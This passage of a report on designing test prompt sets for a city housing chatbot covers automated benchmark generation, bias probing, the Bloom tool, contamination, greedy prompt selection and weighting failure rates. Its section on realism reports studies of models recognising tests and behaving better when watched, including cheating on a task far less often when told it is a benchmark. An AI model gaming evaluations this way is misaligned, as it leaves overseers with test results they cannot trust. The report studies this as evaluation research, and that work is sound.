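4. The test model answers without seeing the articles, and its accuracy goes into the next round.

Finally, the system compares all the topics and picks the one with the highest total of

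novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation.

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, and separation is how far the models' accuracies lie from their average.

"Novelty" here does not mean that the questions are unseen. The system uses each model's accuracy on existing benchmarks to predict its accuracy on the new questions, and calculates

novelty = 1 − rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy.

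A topic scores high if the models rank in an unexpected order on it. For example, Google's Gemini Pro ranked about sixth on existing economics tests but sixteenth on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. A much smaller model, OpenChat-3.5, rose from eighth to second.

| Subject | Human-made tests | AutoBencher without feedback | Full AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
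| Economics | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Science | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

In these novelty scores, the average rank correlation across the three subjects fell from 0.87 for human-made tests to 0.60 for AutoBencher, which appears to be the 27% reduction that Li and colleagues report. The version without feedback achieved about two-thirds of that reduction, so most of the gain came from the final choice among many topics rather than from learning which ones were hard. Nobody had chosen the human-made tests for their novelty in this sense, so the comparison doesn't show that models write more revealing questions than people do.

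AutoBencher's questions are probably not new in the sense this report uses, because their answers come from some of the most-read pages on Wikipedia, which almost every language model has trained on. AutoBencher found gaps in what models retained from familiar material, which is useful but does not test them on unfamiliar cases.

The method is cheap, at about $15 per run, and crowd workers found errors in about 5% of the questions. Writing questions from a source document is worth copying, since the city could give the generator its current housing rules and get a more reliable answer key. The search is less suitable for building a whole test set because it ends with one topic, and Li and colleagues name diversity and coverage as goals for future work. It also looks for weaknesses, so the chatbot will score lower than its average on ordinary questions.

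### Searching for biased replies

In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) apply a similar search to bias. Each question has matched versions that differ only in the user's sex, race or religion. In one question, a male or female co-founder of a company asks for an email proposing how to divide the shares among three founders. The chatbot Grok 4 suggested giving the user 40% in the male version and 33% in the female version.

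When the researchers generated questions without a structure, many were on similar topics. They therefore sorted topics into areas, such as sports within health, and gave each area a quota. Every round has four steps:

1. Raise the quotas of areas whose questions have produced biased replies, lower those of unproductive or much-used areas, and reserve some questions for new areas.
2. Write a question on a new topic, write a new question on an old topic, or improve an existing question.
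3. Get three replies to each version of a question and have a judge compare them.
4. Keep the questions that score above a threshold.

The judge rates three things from 1 to 5: how biased the replies are (B), how relevant the user's group is to a good answer (R), and how openly the replies acknowledge the bias (A). It also records whether the difference comes from a refusal to answer (F, from 0 to 1). A question's score is

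B × (6 − R)/5 × (6 − A)/5 × (1 − F/2).

If B is 4, R is 1, A is 2 and F is 0, the score is 3.2, well above the threshold of 1.8. If the user's group matters to the answer and R is 4, the score falls to 1.3, below the threshold. The search therefore skips questions that should be answered differently for different groups, such as some health questions.

The researchers ran the search on six smaller models and kept about 50 questions per model for each of the three characteristics, or roughly 900 in all. They then read the questions and removed those that were badly formed, irrelevant or too similar to others, and those that asked outright for different treatment, which left 407. Testers should expect to discard a similar share, even after such an elaborate search.

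Nine other models then answered the final questions. More than 65% of the questions about sex drew a biased answer from at least one model, and GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet were the least biased overall. Bias scores were about 40% lower when names, such as those typical of men or women, replaced the explicit labels. These figures can't be used to estimate how often users encounter bias, because a question entered the set only if some model had already given a biased reply to it. The set is better for comparing models and finding where the problems are. A similar search on the housing chatbot might reveal that it gives voucher holders different advice about repairs, a topic the testers would not have thought to try.

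### Bloom

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present an open-source tool from Anthropic that automates the whole process for one behaviour at a time. The tester describes the behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, and may add example conversations. The tool then goes through four stages:

1. Understanding: a model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it comes about.
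2. Ideation: a model writes detailed scenarios, including the situation, the user and the chatbot's standing instructions.
3. Rollout: a model plays the user, and any software tools the target can call, in a conversation with the target. A conversation can be a single message and reply.
4. Judgment: a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model reports on the set as a whole.

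The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. By default, each run produces new scenarios, so two models may be tested on different ones. For single-message tests, the tester can fix the prompts. Gupta and colleagues recommend publishing the settings with every result.

The diversity setting controls how many different scenarios the ideation model writes. For 50 tests at a diversity of 0.2, it writes ten scenarios and then four variations of each. If results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.8, those 50 tests give about as much information as 12 independent tests. At a true rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±28 points, compared with ±14 for 50 independent tests. Gupta and colleagues found that scores varied little between variations of a scenario that almost always or almost never produced the behaviour, but varied a lot when the scenario sometimes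 produced it. The loss of precision therefore depends on the mix of scenarios. A tester who wants an accurate rate is better off with a high diversity setting.

To validate Bloom, the researchers gave models secret instructions to behave in one of ten odd ways, such as flattering users, and checked whether Bloom could tell them from the ordinary versions. Bloom succeeded for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the instructed one.

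They also labelled 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 possible judges. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but with only 40 conversations the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.92. They had also refined the judge's instructions partly based on mistakes that Claude models made, which probably favoured those models. Other judges did much worse, so a tester who changes the judge can't assume the same correlation.

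The choice of generator had a large effect on the prompts. Gupta and colleagues asked for 100 scenarios to test political bias and had a model label the results. They repeated each version three times:

| Version | Resulting prompts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Mostly requests for opinions |
| GPT-5 | Mostly about policy, and almost all neutral |
| Grok 4 | Mostly requests for opinions, with the most Democratic-leaning charged questions |
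| Kimi K2 | Mostly about policy, with more conservative-leaning charged questions |
| Opus with one example from each side | More charged questions on both sides |
| Opus with web search and links to the parties' platforms | Mostly about policy, and largely neutral |

The share of charged questions in a test can change a chatbot's score even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a chatbot gives a slanted reply to 30% of charged questions and 2% of neutral ones. It would give slanted replies to 4.8% of all prompts if 10% of them were charged, and to 18.8% if 60% were.

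Minor settings may matter too. The main text of *Bloom* calls the effect of the generator's reasoning effort negligible, but the appendix reports that switching reasoning off made the prompts almost perfectly balanced between left and right. None of the versions produced many questions about culture, although that was one of the three types the researchers were looking for. If every generator produces too few questions of the same type, combining generators won't fix the shortage, so the tester has to ask for that type explicitly.

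Bloom suits tests of how the housing chatbot behaves, such as whether it discourages tenants from complaining. It is less suitable for checking whether an eviction deadline is correct, because the judge may not have the right answer. It also can't guarantee that two prompts differ by exactly one word, so matched variants still need templates.

### Are model-written prompts new to the target?

Anthropic says it built Bloom partly to avoid contamination, which happens when fixed tests end up in the training data of later models. Writing new prompts for every test largely prevents models from being tested on exact copies of prompts they were trained on, but it does much less to prevent the new prompts from following familiar patterns.

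Suppose the generator and the housing chatbot were both trained on the city's FAQ and thousands of similar pages. If asked for a tenant's question about deposits, the generator will probably produce one of the most common, such as how long the landlord has to return the money. The chatbot is most likely to have learned the answers to these common questions. The generator's tendency to produce typical questions therefore makes its prompts not only repetitive but also similar in pattern to the chatbot's training data.

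The overlap can be even greater if the target has trained on text that the generator wrote. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and contamination with model-written text may explain why different models' replies are so alike, but they did not test either explanation. Low perplexity doesn't show that the target trained on the generator's text, because model-written text often has low perplexity even when it is new.

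The extreme case is a model that writes its own test. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this mainly with translation and found that a model has an advantage on tests it wrote. The advantage came partly from writing the test texts and partly from acting as judge, and it was larger when the model did both. It was large enough for each model to rank itself first, even when the other models' tests agreed on a different order. Telling the models to vary the texts did not remove the advantage, because each model kept to its own style, but a more varied set of texts reduced it.

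By contrast, *MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis with cases written by three models, found no advantage for models on their own cases. GPT-5.1 scored 0.355 on the cases it wrote and 0.367 and 0.360 on those by the other two models. Staab and colleagues found no significant difference in models' bias between questions from searches on their own model family and questions from searches on other families. But GPT-5 mini wrote all of those questions, and the searches differed only in which model's replies guided them.

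The type of test may explain the disagreement. In a translation test, the text to translate is the whole task, so a model may do better on sentences in its own style. A diagnostic case has to match published criteria, so style has less effect. Messages to a housing chatbot probably fall somewhere in between. I would avoid testing a model on prompts it wrote, and would have a model from a second family write part of the set. If the chatbot does clearly better on one family's prompts when both sets cover the same concerns, the choice of model to write the prompts is affecting its score.

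To get new patterns, the tester has to give the model something that is not in its training data, such as an unpublished interview or a rule that changed last month. A model can use the account of the tenant whose landlord wouldn't sign the form for a grab rail to write twenty messages that differ in tone, detail and urgency. Without her account, it probably wouldn't have written about an unsigned form.

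The tester can also find stock prompts by having the generator write a few hundred messages from a bare request such as "Write a question from a tenant." A test prompt that closely resembles one of these messages is probably typical of what models produce. It may still belong in a test of everyday performance, but it is a poor test of how the chatbot handles a case nobody has written about.

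## Choosing a set that is new, varied and complete at once

Suppose the city now has 2,000 candidate prompts from old messages, templates and language models, but staff have time to judge only 200 replies. They would get quite different sets by choosing the 200 prompts with the highest perplexity, the 200 that differ most from one another or the 200 that cover the most concerns.

### Where the aims conflict

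Novelty can conflict with coverage because people tend to describe common problems in familiar words. Deposits account for 400 of every 1,000 messages to the housing office, and many of those messages probably resemble text that is already online. A strict novelty check would therefore remove many prompts about the problem residents raise most often.

Novelty and diversity can both conflict with plausibility, since contrived wording and gibberish score well on them.

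Covering many concerns leaves few prompts for each. With 200 prompts and 80 concerns, each concern gets two or three. A fault that affects 20% of messages about a concern would then go unnoticed more than half the time. Ten prompts per concern would be much safer, but would leave room for only 20 concerns. Even a good selection method can't remove this trade-off, so the city has to decide which concerns deserve more prompts.

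### A selection method

1. Discard invalid prompts. These include prompts that nobody would send and prompts whose replies would reveal nothing about any concern on the list. Keep one prompt from each group of near-copies.
2. Check novelty separately within each concern and each kind of text, using a perplexity band and a search for published answers. If every prompt about a concern fails, write new ones from interviews. Until those are ready, keep the least familiar prompt and report its result separately.
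3. Add prompts one at a time. At each step, choose the one that adds most to a score for coverage and diversity.
4. Read the finished set for stock themes, and check that each group of residents appears in it.

Step 2 matters because a single perplexity band for the whole pool could remove every message in Scots. It could also remove every prompt about grab rails if a model wrote all of those prompts.

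For step 3, the tester needs a score for any set of prompts S. One suitable choice is

F(S) = Σ w_c × (1 − (1 − p)^n_c) + λ × Σ max sim(v, s).

The first sum runs over the concerns, where w_c is the weight of concern c, n_c is the number of prompts in S that test it, and p is the share of messages about a concern on which a faulty chatbot would fail. Each term is the concern's weight multiplied by the chance of exposing such a fault.

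The second sum runs over every candidate v that passed steps 1 and 2, whether or not it is in S. The term max sim(v, s) is v's similarity to the closest prompt s in S, from 0 to 1. The sum is high when every candidate is similar to some prompt in S. It encourages diversity because adding a near-copy of a chosen prompt increases it by almost nothing. The weight λ sets how much diversity counts relative to coverage.

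Both sums have diminishing returns, meaning that a given prompt adds less the more prompts the set already contains. With p = 50%, the first prompt about a concern of weight 8 adds 4 points of coverage, the second adds 2 and the third adds 1.

### A worked example

The city can choose four of these eight invented candidates. The weights are the severity ratings from the coverage example: 3 for deposits, 9 for eviction deadlines, 6 for adaptations and 7 for assistance animals.

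| No. | Prompt | Source | Concern | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "landlord kept $340 of my deposit, says my ferret chewed the blinds. they were like that when i moved in" | Old message | Deposits | 38 |
| 2 | "My flatmate moved out 6 days ago and wants her half of our deposit. Does the landlord owe it to her yet?" | Template | Deposits | 15 |
| 3 | "By what date must my lessor disgorge the sum I lodged?" | Language model | Deposits | 95 |
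| 4 | "Ma flatmate's left an the landlord willnae gie back her hauf o the deposit" | Old message | Deposits | 70 |
| 5 | "notice on my door says 10 days but its dated last week. when do i have to answer" | Old message | Eviction deadlines | 30 |
| 6 | "I found an eviction notice dated 6 days ago. Do I count from that date or from today?" | Template | Eviction deadlines | 13 |
| 7 | "My landlord won't sign the form for my grab rail. Can I go over his head?" | Language model | Adaptations | 14 |
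| 8 | "I'm still training my hearing dog. Can a no-pets building turn us away?" | Language model | Assistance animals | 12 |

Step 1 removes prompt 3, which rewords the FAQ's deposit question in a way no tenant would. For step 2, suppose the other seven fall within the perplexity bands for their kinds of text, and a search finds no published answers to them. A single minimum perplexity of 20 would have removed prompts 2, 6, 7 and 8, leaving no prompts about adaptations or assistance animals.

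For step 3, let p = 50% and λ = 1. Suppose the similarities are 0.8 between prompts 5 and 6, 0.7 between 2 and 4, 0.5 between 1 and 4, 0.4 between 1 and 2, and 0.2 between 2 and 6, whose templates share some wording. All other pairs have similarity 0, and each prompt has similarity 1 to itself.

In the first round, prompt 6 adds 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 points of coverage. It also adds 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 2 points of diversity, for its similarity to itself and to prompts 5 and 2. The total is 6.5, the highest of any prompt. The table shows what each prompt would add in each round, with the winner in bold:

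| Prompt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ferret) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 (flatmate, template) | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 4 (flatmate, Scots) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | **3.5** |
| 5 (notice, old message) | 6.3 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 6 (notice, template) | **6.5** | | | |
| 7 (grab rail) | 4.0 | 4.0 | **4.0** | |
| 8 (hearing dog) | 4.5 | **4.5** | | |

Once prompt 6 is in the set, the gain from adding prompt 5 falls from 6.3 to 2.45 because the two prompts have nearly the same meaning. The final set is prompts 6, 8, 7 and 4, which cover all four concerns and come from all three sources.

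Picking the four prompts with the highest perplexity would instead give prompts 3, 4, 1 and 5, three of which are about deposits. Even if prompt 3 counted as valid, the first sum would be 7.1, compared with 12.5 for the greedy set. Removing prompt 3 beforehand wouldn't help, because prompt 2, which has the next-highest perplexity, is also about deposits.

The diversity term affects the last choice. A second eviction prompt would add 2.25 points of coverage and a first deposit prompt only 1.5, so a set chosen for coverage alone would include nothing about deposits. In this example, the same four prompts are chosen for any λ between about 0.42 and 10. The value of λ may matter more in a larger pool, so a tester should try several and see which prompts change.

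The second sum also depends on how many candidates in the pool address each concern. If 900 are about deposits and 10 are about assistance animals, the sum will favour prompts that resemble the 900. Averaging the similarities within each concern before adding them up prevents this.

### How good greedy selection is

Choosing the best prompt at each step doesn't always produce the best set, and checking every possible set is out of the question when the city is choosing 200 prompts from 2,000. But Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible score, under these conditions:

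- The score of an empty set is zero.
- Adding a prompt never lowers the score.
- Returns diminish: a prompt never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it.
- The only limit is on the number of prompts.

The proof is short. Suppose the best set of b prompts scores B, and the greedy set so far scores F. Adding all b prompts from the best set would raise the score by at least B − F. Because returns diminish, at least one of them would add at least (B − F)/b by itself. The greedy choice adds at least as much, so each step closes at least a fraction 1/b of the remaining gap. After b steps the gap is at most

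(1 − 1/b)^b × B ≤ B/e.

For four prompts, this guarantees at least 68% of the best score. In the housing example, the greedy set reaches the best score, 18.5.

The conditions rule out some natural ways to score a set. If a concern counts as covered only when it has ten valid prompts, only the tenth raises the score, so a greedy program has no basis for choosing the first nine. Average distance between prompts also breaks the conditions, because adding a prompt can lower the average. Capping the number of prompts from each source weakens the guarantee to 50%. The guarantee applies only to the score F, so it doesn't protect against bad weights or a missing concern.

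### Choosing the prompt farthest from the rest

Software testers have a simpler rule, adaptive random testing, in which the next test is the one farthest from those already run. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (Yoon, Feldt and Yoo, 2025) tried it on 46 prompt templates with known answers, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. At each step, a program draws some unused inputs from a pool, measures each one's distance to the nearest input already run, and runs the one with the greatest distance.

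The best version of the rule measured distance by compression. If two texts compressed together take up little more space than one alone, they are similar. To compare methods, Yoon and colleagues used a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when failures turn up earlier. Running the inputs in random order scores about 50. These four tasks show how much the results varied:

| Task | Random order | Compression distance | Embedding distance |
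|---|---|---|---|
| Working out where a list of directions leads | 48.3 | 82.6 | 48.7 |
| Classifying encyclopaedia entries | 50.1 | 51.9 | 66.6 |
| Judging Amazon reviews | 52.2 | 45.9 | 59.7 |
| Logical deduction about three objects | 49.9 | 35.6 | 45.5 |

Yoon and colleagues report that compression distance improved the score by 7.24% on average and by up to 34.3% (p = 0.007). Their results for individual tasks suggest that the average is a relative improvement, worth about 3.6 points on the 100-point scale, while the maximum is a gain of 34.3 points on the directions task. Compression distance did worse than random order on 17 of the 46 templates. The inputs it selected also led to replies with 9.5% more unique words.

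Embedding distance brought no statistically significant improvement overall, although earlier studies found that it matches people's judgements of diversity better than wording measures do. Some of the tasks, such as completing strings of brackets, suit embeddings badly. Embeddings did better on the reviews and encyclopaedia entries, which are more like residents' messages, so the housing testers should try both kinds of measure.

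In another version, the program measured distance only from inputs that the model had already handled correctly. It could then pick inputs close to earlier failures, and it found failures slightly faster on 32 of the 46 templates. This version is useful for working out what causes a fault, but by design it finds several examples of the same fault.

All the inputs came from existing datasets, so nearly all were presumably valid. In the city's raw pool, though, the farthest prompt might be one nobody would send, so the testers should use this rule only after steps 1 and 2. The rule also doesn't account for how serious each concern is. It is most useful for deciding which prompts to run first when staff may not have time to judge them all.

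### Realism

A prompt can be valid, new and different from the rest but still look like a test. A fourth requirement is therefore realism, meaning how closely a prompt resembles real users' messages in wording, format and setting.

Models can often tell tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell the two apart, it relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A realistic set will therefore contain a few prompts that look like tests.

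A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified 99.9% of runs on AIME, a mathematics competition, as tests, but its written reasoning in those runs never mentioned an evaluation of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Its reasoning mentioned such an evaluation in 26.8% of runs on tests designed to reveal scheming and in 0.018% of real conversations.

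Newer models seem to consider more often whether they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings of the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model didn't necessarily conclude each time that it was in a test, and the news report gives no comparable figure for ordinary use. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went within months from almost never recognising tests to nearly the level of US models.

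There is less evidence about how awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. A judge linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

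In one experiment, awareness of being tested made a model look better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and this comparison used only one task.

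Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite. They compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective substantially improved its results, and telling it an incorrect one substantially worsened them. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated an incorrect objective. Models may therefore do badly in an artificial test because they misunderstand its purpose.

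Most of this evidence comes from agents on long tasks, so the effect on a chatbot answering a single housing question may be much smaller. But a prompt such as "As a wheelchair user, may I be lawfully refused a grab rail?" could easily look like a test of discrimination and draw an unusually careful reply. The wording "landlord says no to grab rail, is that allowed" has almost the same meaning without that signal. The testers should also leave out question numbers and answer options, start a new conversation for each prompt, and keep the chatbot's usual standing instructions.

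The housing testers can measure realism by showing a judge pairs of messages, one real and one from the test set, and asking which is real. If the judge can't tell them apart, it will pick the test prompt about half the time. Williams and colleagues used a similar check on coding agent runs in which another model simulated the tools. With a basic simulation, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator could use material such as the original conversation and the project's code. With 200 pairs, the testers could estimate how often the judge picks the test prompt to within about 7 percentage points. If the rate is far below 50%, the judge's explanations may show which details to change.

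### From a balanced set to a failure rate

A set that gives rare concerns plenty of prompts does not represent real use. Suppose the city sends the chatbot 100 prompts about deposits and 100 about assistance animals, and the chatbot fails on 4 of the deposit prompts and 40 of the assistance animal prompts. The set's failure rate is 44/200, or 22%.

Residents send 400 messages about deposits for every 20 about assistance animals. At the same failure rates, the chatbot would fail on 16 + 8 = 24 of those 420 messages, or 5.7%. To get this from the test results, the tester multiplies the failure rate for each concern, f_c, by the concern's share of real messages, q_c:

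failure rate in use = Σ q_c × f_c = 0.952 × 4% + 0.048 × 40% = 5.7%.

If the prompts within each concern are independent, the standard error is

√( Σ q_c² × f_c(1 − f_c) / n_c ),

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.7 points. A random sample of 200 real messages on these two subjects would do slightly better, at ±3.2 points. But it would contain only about ten messages about assistance animals, so the interval for that concern would be roughly ±31 points, compared with ±10 for the balanced set.

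Reweighting works only if the prompts about each concern resemble real messages about it, and the novelty check can prevent this. Suppose three quarters of real deposit messages are stock questions, and the chatbot fails on 2% of those and 10% of the rest. Its overall failure rate on deposit messages is then 4%. A test that left out stock questions would find 10%, and the reweighted total would be 11.4%, twice its true value. To avoid this, the tester would have to include stock questions and weight them separately.

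The same problem affects prompts that testers choose because they expect the chatbot to fail, and weighting by concern won't correct it.

Keeping two sets is simpler, with a random sample of real messages for estimating the failure rate and a selected set for finding faults. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) makes a similar division. The company replays ordinary conversations to estimate how often problems occur, but says these experiments can't measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it relies on targeted tests for rare, severe risks. The city would be able to measure only much more common failures. If the chatbot mishandled an emergency in 1 of every 2,000 messages, staff would need to judge about 6,000 random messages for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

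### Keeping the set new

Publishing the prompts would let outsiders check the test but also let developers train on them. Sculley and colleagues recommend treating a test as leaked once someone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. By this standard, if the chatbot runs on another company's computers, a set is fully new only the first time the city uses it. A contract that forbids training on the messages reduces the risk, but the city can't easily verify that the company follows it.

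Sculley and colleagues have seen many leaks at Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning competitions, so the rule may be less excessive than it seems. Every major language model they had tested contained detailed information about the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets. During a competition to predict earthquakes, a few teams gained an advantage even from a research paper that only described the hidden test data, with summary statistics and a graph.

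The city could divide its material like this:

| Publish | Keep private |
|---|---|
| The list of concerns, their weights and who set them | The prompts and expected answers |
| The rules for validity, novelty and selection | Unused candidates and unpublished templates |
| The reference model's version and the novelty scores for the set as a whole | The interviews and old messages behind the prompts |
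| The number of prompts and failures for each concern, with confidence intervals | The details of unusual situations |
| A few sample prompts that the city won't use again | The rest of the set, until the city retires it |

The city can also publish a cryptographic hash of the private file, a short code that changes if a single character of the file changes. When the city later releases the prompts, anyone can use the hash to check that they are the ones it used.

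If the city keeps the prompts secret, disabled tenants can't tell from a list of concerns whether the prompts describe their problems properly. The city could let representatives of each group confidentially read the prompts about that group's concerns. An outside auditor could check the whole set and the judgements of the chatbot's replies.

Using new prompts for every test also makes it harder to measure progress. Reusing the same prompts each year would make the comparison more precise, as matched variants do, but leaked prompts might account for part of any improvement. Sculley and colleagues would accept losing exact repeatability, and propose repeatable procedures instead of fixed sets of prompts.

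If last year's version of the chatbot is still available, the city can avoid most of this loss by running both versions on the new set at the same time. Both then answer the same prompts, and neither has been tested on them before. The city can also test the new version on prompts the city has retired and published. If the new version improves much more on those than on equally difficult private prompts, the published ones have probably leaked into its training data.
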